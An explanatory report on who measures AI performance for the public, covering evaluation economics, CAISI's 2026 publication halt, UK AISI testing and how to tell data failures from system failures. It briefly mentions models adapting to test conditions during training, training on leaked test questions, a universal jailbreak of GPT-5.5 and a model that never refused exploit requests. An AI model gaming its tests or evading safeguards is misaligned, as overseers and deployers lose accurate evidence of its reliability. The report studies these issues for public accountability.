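# Who measures AI system performance for the public when governments stop testing or stop publishing

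## What is public-good measurement of AI, and why is too little of it produced?

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence to find out what it can do, how often it fails and what harm it might cause. Companies test the AI they build, universities and specialist firms test it from outside, and since 2023 several governments have run their own testing bodies. Many organisations that need the findings, such as a hospital choosing software that writes up consultations or a bank automating its loan checks, do little testing themselves. Public-good measurement is measurement of AI performance whose results anyone may read and use, whoever paid for it.

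Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company that makes the Claude models, defines an evaluation as an input given to an AI system plus a method for grading the output. The grader may be a computer program, another model or a person. Testers repeat each task because outputs vary from run to run. An AI with a 75% chance of success on a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 cubed), so a buyer can learn little about reliability from one pass. The grader also has to check the actual outcome, such as whether a reservation exists in the database after a flight-booking assistant reports that it has booked the flight.

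### The model and the system around it

A model is a trained network. An AI system is the model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, safeguards and interface. A developer is an organisation that builds and supplies a model, and a deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to use. One company can be both, as when it runs its own chatbot, but the hospital in the example above is only a deployer and usually knows little about how the model was made. A third-party evaluator tests the system and is neither its developer nor its deployer.

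Testing a model and testing the whole system can produce different results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, collected cases in which the same model was run in different harnesses, the software around the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another. Six leading models run in the first harness differed by only 4.9 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between comparable models.

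That is probably too strong as a general rule. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that almost all such comparisons rest on a single run of each combination. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses, then reran the same combinations unchanged. On the hardest tasks, swapping the harness typically changed 13% of outcomes, and so did a plain rerun. But some pairings did differ. One harness trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model and led a rival harness by 14 points with another model. A deployer cannot know beforehand whether its own pairing is one of these, so even this more sceptical study gives it a reason to test the combination.

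The setting also matters. According to *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), behaviour in use depends on the model, the software around it and the context, which includes the users, the task and the human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong test scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. Even testing the model alone may become harder, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) predicts that outsiders will often be unable to separate a model from the undisclosed components that ship with it.

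*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply to a stated version and use of a defined service, never to a model family or brand. The same model might draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and perhaps only the screening warrants an outside check.

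### Test results as a public good

In economics, whether something is a "public good" has little to do with who supplies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the usual two conditions. The good must be non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep non-payers from using it. National defence meets both conditions, while a grain of rice meets neither.

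Published test results are both non-rival and non-excludable. When one clinic reads an error rate on a website, other clinics can still use it, and the tester cannot charge everyone who reads it. A tester can instead put the results behind a subscription, which makes them what economists call a club good. Like a film in a cinema, they are still non-rival, but only people who pay can see them. Whether a measurement becomes a public good therefore depends on a decision to publish it, and publishing makes it hard to recover the cost.

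Suppose that 100 deployers use the same AI product in much the same way, that a thorough evaluation of it would cost $300,000, and that the results would be worth $20,000 to each deployer in errors avoided and better purchasing. A deployer that paid alone would lose $280,000, so none does. Yet the results would be worth $2 million to the 100 together, $1.7 million more than they cost. If every deployer contributed $3,000, each would come out $17,000 ahead. But a deployer that contributed nothing and read the results anyway would come out $20,000 ahead, so all 100 have a reason to let others pay. If only 14 contribute, they cannot cover the cost even if each pays the full $20,000 that the results are worth to it.

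The price in this example is realistic. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an academic project called the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine tests once each. Running every test eight times, enough for statistically credible results, would cost roughly $320,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that such costs already strain small academic groups, and links them to the rise of private testing firms with more capital, such as Artificial Analysis.

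Esposito and Zhang (2026) generalise the argument in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. Let B be how well a test distinguishes good systems from bad ones, V(B) the value of that to society, and C(I) the cost of investing an amount I in the test. The best investment for society maximises V(B) − C(I). A private producer captures only a share α of the value, between 0 and 1, so it maximises αV(B) − C(I). Because it counts only part of the benefit but all of the cost, it invests too little. In the example above, a lone deployer's α is one hundredth.

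This predicts some measurement, but too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in laboratory experiments where people can keep money or put it into a shared pot, contributions typically reach 40% to 60% of what would be best for the group, and fall as the game goes on. Academic and non-profit testing of AI fits this pattern fairly well.

The argument also weakens as a test becomes more specific to one deployer. If a hospital checks an AI system against its own records and staff habits, the results are valuable mainly to that hospital, so it has a private reason to pay for the test. The shortage should be worst for tests of widely used models and of products that many deployers run in similar form.

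### The developer's reason to pay

The developer, which sells to all 100 deployers, may well gain enough to pay for the whole evaluation. If a good published score would bring it $1 million in extra profit, the test is worth the $300,000 cost, and the deployers can read the results for free.

But the developer's million depends on a good score, while each deployer's $20,000 depends on an accurate one. If an honest test finds that the product mishandles one unusual case in ten, the deployers learn what they need to know and the developer loses sales. Esposito and Zhang add this conflict to their model by letting a company spend money on improving real quality, tuning its system to the test, or influencing the test's design. The more that depends on the score, the greater the return on influencing the design. A company can raise its score without falsifying any numbers if it has a say in which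 abilities the test covers, which failures it leaves out and when an unflattering set of questions is retired.

Outsiders can't easily establish how much of this happens, but developers' own reporting has gaps where one would expect them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) finds that outside evaluators often supply the most thorough analyses of bias and unequal performance, topics on which developers report little or nothing. One interviewee from a for-profit company acknowledged that developers hesitate to highlight risks. Outside evaluators still depend on developers for much of the information they need.

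### Who pays, who tests, who sees the results and who acts on them

Different bodies can hold these four roles, though discussions of AI testing often treat them as one job. It matters a good deal which roles a given body holds. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers now largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public learns.

In the earlier example of the 100 deployers, a charitable foundation could pay for the testing, a university laboratory could do it, everyone could see the results, and each deployer could act on them by buying or refusing the product. If the developer pays instead and everything else stays the same, the results are still public, but the laboratory has a reason to please the developer. If the government pays and tests but keeps the results to itself, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done since June 2026,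 the testing may be excellent, but the deployers are no better informed than before.

Institutions that take part in a joint test may also do different parts of the work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 international exercise in which Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record does not show Kenya running any model. Kenyan staff are listed as co-authors, but it is unclear from the record whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone. Adan and colleagues count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluator meets three conditions, any one of which it may meet without the others: it can use its own judgement and publish without undue influence, it can run and repeat the tests, and it can continue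 the work over time.

The people who act on test results may have had no part in producing them, so they are easy to overlook. A developer can fix a fault, a regulator can restrict a product, an insurer can raise a premium and a deployer can decide not to use the product, and each needs somewhat different evidence. Kalkar and colleagues criticize current proposals for confusing whom to evaluate with whose decisions the evidence should inform. Three of the eight US measures they list, including both federal proposals, address catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. This focus gives a hospital little help in choosing its software, though it may be the right priority for a regulator.

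### Public results and secret questions

There is a strong reason for public-good measurement to keep some material, such as test questions, private. Once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This is the trap in the title of *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, summer 2026). The economist Charles Goodhart made the same observation about monetary policy in 1975. Volkswagen later used software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over.

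AI tests can become unreliable without anyone intending it. Developers train models on huge quantities of text from the internet, which includes published test questions. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that several standard tests had accidentally been included in the training data. A high score may then reflect memorized answers. Gasser and colleagues add that a model can also adapt to test conditions during training, even if no engineer designed it to.

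Esposito and Zhang express the damage as a formula for how much a single question helps to tell the best models apart: φ(θ − c)(1 − z). Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best current models. φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that every model gets right or every model gets wrong doesn't help to tell them apart. The term z runs from 0, for a question no developer could have prepared for, to 1, for a question that has leaked completely and no longer helps to distinguish models. A fixed public test therefore becomes less useful both as models improve and as its questions leak.

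Any number of people can use a test's results, which makes them non-rival in the sense used earlier, but its questions are rival because a developer that trains on one spoils it for every later user. Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping live questions secret and publishing the procedure: who governs the test, how experts write the questions, how the testers check for leaks and when they retire old questions. Because readers cannot inspect the questions behind a surprising score, they have to take more on trust, so it matters more who runs the test.

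Gasser and colleagues accept that withholding questions is necessary but doubt that it is enough, because developers learn a test's style and aims even when they never see its questions. They would have every major test expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still measures what it was meant to, and would use several evaluators with different incentives.

### Public funding, and the case for letting buyers pay

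Esposito and Zhang conclude that governments should fund evaluation as they fund other measurement infrastructure. They propose public institutes modelled on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology or Britain's National Physical Laboratory, with legal protection from the companies whose systems they test and a duty to report regularly to the public. Funding would have to continue because tests become less useful over time, and they expect each replacement to cost more than the last because few experts can write questions that still challenge the best models. As evidence of this scarcity, they report that experts doing the hardest quarter of such work earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those doing the easiest quarter. These data come from micro1, a platform that supplies expert evaluators and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the argument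 that too little is invested in evaluation doesn't depend on them.

One reply is that buyers and insurers could pay. Economists long used the lighthouse as their standard example of something only the state would build, but British lighthouses were often funded by dues that shipowners paid at the ports. Ships that didn't pay could be kept out of the ports, though not prevented from using the light, so linking the dues to port use raised the money. An insurer could similarly test an AI product and recover the cost through premiums. If it covered 20 of the 100 deployers in the example, the results would be worth up to $400,000 to its customers, and it could pay for the $300,000 evaluation alone.

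This reply shows that testing need not wait for a government, but it is less convincing about publication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopping centre that offers free parking and loses its customers to a cheaper rival next door, which has no car park to pay for. An insurer that published its tests would face the same problem, because a competitor could read them, avoid spending $300,000 on its own, and charge less. The insurer therefore has reason to share the results only with its customers, which makes them a club good.

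Buyers who test for themselves duplicate each other's work. If each of the 100 deployers spent $15,000 on its own small test, together they would spend $1.5 million, five times the price of the thorough evaluation, and still not have one. Esposito and Zhang already see this pattern in companies' private testing, which they describe as fragmented and non-cumulative. Sharing detailed results would avoid some of this waste, and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calls for a common format so that groups can reuse each other's results instead of paying for the same tests again. Someone would still have to pay for the first run and agree to release the results.

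Governments can pay for AI testing without doing it themselves. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, favoured federal support for independent auditors, which could include research grants, datasets and computing power. It also wanted the government to build its own capacity to run evaluations in case the auditors' work fell short.

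## Have governments stopped testing AI, and what has the public lost?

Governments have mostly not stopped testing AI. The American and British governments still test the most advanced models, and Britain still publishes much of what it finds. In June 2026, US officials told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its model reviews, though the order has had exceptions. The clearest cut to testing itself came a year earlier, when the Pentagon's weapons-testing office lost about half its staff.

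### What an agency can supply

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department laboratory that houses CAISI, has tested face recognition software since 2000. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers against photographs the developers never see, applies the same error measures to all of it, and publishes the scores under each developer's name. In 2019 it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs from police, visa and border files that a private tester would struggle to obtain. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or Black as when they were white. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, so buyers could see that the gap was avoidable and which products avoided it. NIST was still adding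 new results in 2025.

Hidden data is just as useful for testing language models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a new model from the Chinese company Z.ai with American ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, CAISI's own private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The wider gap may partly reflect a harder test. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

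Testing every vendor with one method is harder for language models than for face recognition, because small choices in the set-up change the scores. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai supplied and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had configured the model properly.

In July 2026 NIST began applying the face recognition approach to newer AI. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme, which tests models on datasets their developers cannot see. It starts with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Outside researchers can contribute a dataset and a task, and NIST runs leading models on them and reports how the models compare. Developers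 can submit their own models and see how they rank against competitors on the same criteria.

In the programme's opening phase, NIST is accepting only a limited number of outside models and tasks, and it has cautioned that scores on so few datasets don't predict performance across real-world uses. Submission is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can choose not to submit. The hospital choosing note-taking software can't yet get its answer from the programme. NIST plans to cover written language later, and a group of hospitals could then, in principle, contribute a suitable dataset.

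### CAISI before the June order

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their models. Late that year it published the results of tests it had run with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

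The 2025 change narrowed the centre's work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its current mandate, which is to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign models for security flaws and malign influence. An AI system that invents symptoms in a patient's notes or wrongly refuses a loan falls largely outside this mandate, as it already did a year before CAISI was told to stop publishing.

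CAISI's access to models still grew. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated terms. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could measure the models' most dangerous capabilities. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. Later that month the Commerce Department removed details of the new agreements from its website without explanation, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported.

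The public saw few of those 40 evaluations. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from September 2025 and spring 2026, but seems to include no report devoted to a single American model after the joint tests of 2024. The June order therefore closed a publication channel that CAISI had barely used for American models. The immediate loss was smaller than the headlines suggested, though the May agreements had given CAISI much more that it could have published.

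### The June order and its exceptions

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. It let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Companies could volunteer their models for government review up to 30 days before a wider release.

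A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats the report and names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. According to the same account, CAISI was still evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

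CAISI nevertheless kept publishing reports on Chinese models. It released a 21-page report on GLM-5.2 in July. A joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed within days, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 came later. CAISI has also issued guidance, including a draft, open for comment until February 2027, on how to measure whether AI makes harmful tasks easier for people.

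These reports sometimes include American results for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report names the American models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and its Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. The text of UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is less specific. Kimi K3 got on average to step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. "The most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5 steps, a figure that is little help to a security team choosing between two American products.

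CAISI now publishes full reports only on the models that others could most easily test, which is almost the reverse of what would help the public most. GLM-5.2, for example, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it, so a university or private firm could do much of the same testing. CAISI's main advantage over other testers is its access to unreleased American models and to versions without safeguards, which outsiders cannot get unless a developer agrees. It publishes no full reports on these.

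Even on Chinese models, CAISI publishes less than it did. In its September 2025 evaluation, NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. In a letter, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complains that CAISI has stopped publishing such findings, although the administration's AI plan directed it to evaluate Chinese models for propaganda and publish "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 report supports the complaint, since it has sections on capabilities, security and safeguards but none on propaganda or censorship.

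### A testing framework nobody outside can read

The executive order also called for a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were by then calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc". On 10 September CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished.

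Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping test questions secret, but the government is also withholding the testing procedure. Outsiders cannot tell which models qualify for testing, what counts as a dangerous result or what happens after one.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act at the start of September. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group calling the framework a "secret de facto regulatory regime", and Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports that the group suspects secrecy could hide corruption. In a separate letter, groups on the left and the right asked for the framework's release. The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information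 on AI Testing Framework* reports that the National Cyber Director's office later declined to produce key documents. Companies and officials can therefore settle what the tests require without anyone else checking, though none of this shows that the framework is corrupt or badly designed.

### The security case for secrecy

The *Journal* linked the June order to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An attacker might learn from a detailed public report which model to use and which of its safeguards are weakest. Some federal officials also worry that foreign spies could target the government's access to unreleased models. That risk is a reason to guard the models closely, but it has less bearing on whether to publish scores once a model is on sale.

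Some of the pressure to resume publishing comes from the president's party. In a letter included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supports the NSA's role and accepts that foreign states could exploit weaknesses in AI. He still wants CAISI's research published "to the extent possible", because it helps other researchers and lets businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

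CAISI's reports suggest that a government can publish test results without revealing the test questions. To test GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI used 30 malicious hacking requests and a set of sensitive biology questions. It kept these private and published how often each model complied. But the results themselves can also help attackers. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop software exploits in its tests, and the model is free for anyone to download and can't be recalled.

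An early warning about a weakness in an open-weight model arguably does more good than harm, because there is no fix to wait for. With a closed model, which the developer runs on its own servers, publishing a weakness before the developer has repaired it would help attackers, but that is only a reason to delay publication. Software security researchers commonly tell a company about a flaw privately and publish once it has had time to fix it, and AI testers could do the same. Testers have good reasons to withhold attack methods and to delay publishing some findings. The case for never publishing a released model's scores looks much weaker, especially since CAISI published several such scores in July.

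### Britain's access to American models

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) partly fills the gap because it tests American models and some of its findings become public. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI judged it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. After six hours of expert effort, it also found a universal jailbreak, which gets past the model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that developers' published reports on later models (OpenAI's on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable) listed multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered and none from CAISI.

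UK AISI also publishes its own comparisons. In July 2026 it compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with leading closed models at hacking. The tests included short tasks at four levels of difficulty and longer attacks on simulated networks. In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) quotes the institute calling this its first public analysis of the gap, which had narrowed during the year.

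UK AISI's testing depends on American companies sharing their models, and in 2026 the US government briefly discouraged them from doing so. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. A month later the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but had since reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries the story and notes that neither the administration nor the companies had responded to requests for comment. The request probably explains Anthropic's decision, but neither report establishes this.

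The two governments kept working together on Chinese models, releasing a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July and updating it in August. For American models, though, the autumn's events showed that a foreign agency is a fragile substitute. Published results are a public good, so a hospital in Ohio can read a British report as easily as one in Leeds can. But neither hospital's government can make the developer cooperate with the testers, and Washington can ask the developer not to cooperate without losing anything itself.

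### Is a government evaluator independent?

CAISI does not rely on fees from the companies it tests, so it avoids one of the pressures on private evaluators. But it depends on the government, and its leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April its new director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Press reports attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run the centre as acting director alongside his main job.

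ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, cites two anonymous former government officials who said that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect that closeness to the president would bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

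The AP puts the U.S. testing center's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer puts the center's funds for the year at about $15 million because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. At the earlier example's price of $300,000 for a thorough evaluation, $10 million would pay for 33 evaluations and leave almost nothing for salaries. A bill in Congress would raise the center's funding to $20 million and write its role into law, which would make the center harder for a president to sideline or abolish.

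CAISI comes closest to meeting the condition on running and repeating tests, one of three that Adan and colleagues set for an independent evaluation. It downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on cloud servers it controlled, and can repeat the tests at any time. It needs the developer's consent to test unreleased American models, and officials outside the centre currently decide whether it may publish on American models. Its small budget and frequent changes of director make it doubtful that it can keep the work going.

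The centre's mandate also gives it a reason to make Chinese products, the main subject of its publications, look bad. The Commerce Department gave it the job of defending American interests against "burdensome" foreign regulation and helping to secure US dominance of international AI standards. The GLM-5.2 report doesn't read as though it was written to disparage the model, however. In it, CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found it apparently harder to hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. The more serious bias may be in what CAISI chooses to publish, because a reader who sees whole reports about Chinese models' weak safeguards and none about American ones cannot easily compare the two.

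Britain's institute is close to its government too. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in 2025. Transformer treats these links as a source of influence, and they probably are. They would also make it easier for ministers to pressure the institute. An evaluator's independence seems to depend less on how close it is to government than on whether it has secure funding and whether anyone can stop it from publishing.

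### The Pentagon's test office

CAISI's unpublished results could still be released, but staff cuts at a testing body can mean that tests are never run and there are no results to release. Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check whether weapons work in realistic conditions, separately from the armed services that buy them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors, which he expected to save more than $300 million a year.

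This office matters for AI because it oversees the testing of whole systems. A model that identifies vehicles well in a laboratory may do worse in a drone with a vibrating camera, a poor radio link and a tired operator, and an operational test can reveal that. Hegseth argued that the office was doing redundant work that the law did not require. The armed services still test their own equipment, and the office kept its legal duties, so independent operational testing has not ended. But with half the staff, the office will have to examine fewer systems or examine each one less closely, while more of those systems contain AI.

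### Lost, remaining and never provided

Government testing never provided some of the protections that deployers might now miss. After UK AISI found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, OpenAI changed its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair had worked. Neither the American nor the British institute could have blocked the release, and OpenAI had no duty to act on their findings. American officials can restrict models, as they did in 2026 by imposing export controls on Mythos and Fable, but according to Transformer, CAISI's tests had little influence on that decision.

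Neither institute set out to test the products that most organisations buy. US regulators crash-test cars and publish the results for each one, but no agency has done anything comparable for the AI systems that write clinical notes or screen loan applications.

| State in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Lost or reduced | CAISI's freedom to publish reports on American models; its published findings on propaganda in Chinese models; about half the staff of the Pentagon's test office |
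| Continuing in secret | CAISI's tests of American models; the classified measurement of hacking ability; the August framework |
| Continuing in public | CAISI's reports on the capabilities and safeguards of Chinese models, and its guidance; NIST's blind-data programme; UK AISI's research and some of its findings on American models |
| Never provided | Routine public tests of AI products as deployers use them; guaranteed access to final safeguards; a duty on developers to act on what either institute finds |

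## When an AI system gives a wrong result, how can one tell whether the data or the system failed?

An AI system's result may be marked wrong because the data was bad, the system failed, or the test itself was wrong. For example, a hospital might use an AI system to draft discharge summaries from patient records. A reviewer finds a summary that lists a blood thinner, but according to the reviewer's own notes, the patient has stopped taking it.

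Suppose an AI system's summary lists a drug that, according to a reviewer's notes, the patient has stopped taking. If the pharmacy's records were three weeks out of date and still listed the drug, this is a data failure, a wrong result caused by data that were missing, stale, corrupted or outside the range the system was specified for. If the records correctly showed that the patient had stopped the drug, it is a system failure, in which the model or another part of the AI system caused the error. If the patient restarted the drug that morning and the reviewer's notes were old, the summary was right. This is a test failure, in which a faulty answer key, scoring method or test set-up makes a correct result look wrong or a wrong one look correct.

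The summary reads the same in all three cases, so nobody can identify the cause from it alone. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) notes that with chatbots, an out-of-date document index and an unannounced model update can both appear as a "wrong output", though the first requires new documents and the second a conversation with the supplier.

### What the supplier promised

Whether an error counts as a data failure or a system failure depends partly on which inputs the supplier promised the system would handle. Suppose a supplier sells tumour-detection software specified for slides from one make of scanner. If a hospital switches to another make and the software starts to miss tumours, that is a data failure, because the slides are outside the specification. If the supplier had promised that the software would work with any scanner, the same misses would be a system failure.

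The same reasoning applies to missing data. A bank's system might score a loan application that has no income figure. The system failed if the supplier promised that it would reject incomplete applications, but the data failed if the contract required the bank to send only complete ones.

Errors in a document collection are hard to classify because the collection is both data and part of the AI system. It helps to ask who agreed to keep it current. An outdated drug leaflet is a system failure if the supplier sold the hospital a service with up-to-date drug information. If the hospital loads its own policies and forgets to replace an old one, it has supplied bad data.

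The promise may also differ from one person to the next. Bajaj recounts how Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. No part of the system checked the chatbot's claims against the current policy. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The airline might still have argued with its software supplier over who was at fault, but that made no difference to the passenger.

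Suppliers of general-purpose chatbots often don't specify acceptable inputs this precisely. When they don't, tests can show which repair removes an error but not who should have made the repair.

### Checking the test before blaming the system

The answer key is the first thing to check, and checking it matters more as AI systems improve. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The best agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 49 correctly. Its score first looked lower because several of those correct answers disagreed with the experts' solutions. When the experts rechecked their solutions to these problems, they found subtle errors in each.

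The physicists also found that two questions did not fully specify which mathematical conventions to use, so they changed the answer key to accept those the agents had chosen. Another agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, got no credit for one problem because it repeatedly hit its output limit and gave no valid answer. It solved the same problem in a second round of testing without web search. A score of zero is fair if a user needs an answer, but it is poor evidence that the model can't do the physics.

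Answer-key errors matter more as systems improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 of every 100 questions, and that these errors are unrelated to the system's own. A system that truly errs on 20 questions in 100 will show about 23 apparent errors, of which about 3 are correct answers marked wrong. A system that errs on only 1 in 100 will show about 5 apparent errors, of which about 4 are correct answers. Anyone who investigates the better system's apparent errors without checking the key will mostly look for faults in the system that don't exist.

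Reviewers tend to recheck only the answers that differ from the answer key. That probably did little harm in the physics test, where a wrong key and a wrong answer are unlikely to be the same long number. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a borrower will default, the two can easily match by chance. A careful reviewer therefore also checks a sample of the answers marked right.

The reference outcome, the answer or event against which a tester judges the output, must also come from outside the system. Bajaj illustrates the danger with Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, which was not AI. Auditors treated its figures as the truth, and the Post Office wrongly prosecuted more than 700 branch operators for shortfalls that the software had produced.

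A test can also have a correct answer key but be run on the wrong system. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections. In October, 14% of their answers about the practicalities of voting were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, through which programmers send requests to the model. The non-profit said it had got similar results on the web interface.

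Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because a chatbot may have help that the model alone lacks. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT draws on voting information that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. A tester who questioned the same model through a developer interface would presumably miss this information. People who had tested five models on election questions through developer interfaces already acknowledged in a 2024 Las Vegas Sun article that the chatbots don't always give the same answers.

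But if the web results were comparable, the missing safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate. Testers could settle the matter by putting the same questions to both interfaces several times on the same day and publishing an error rate for each. Testing on the same day matters because products can change during a study. States United's *AI and Elections* found that Google's AI switched from written summaries to lists of links around 2 February 2026, partway through a study of how it answered voters' questions. Both rates would be useful, the chatbot's to voters and the developer interface's to companies building their own voting assistants on Claude.

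### Replaying the errors

Once the test is known to be sound, the most direct way to find the cause of a wrong result is to rerun the failed cases, changing one thing at a time. This replay has four steps.

1. Check the reference outcome. Someone who has not seen the system's answer works out the correct one from the original evidence. Cases in which the reference was wrong are test failures and drop out of the count.
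2. Rerun each remaining case unchanged, with the same inputs, settings and version of the system. This is the control.
3. Rerun each case with corrected data and nothing else changed.
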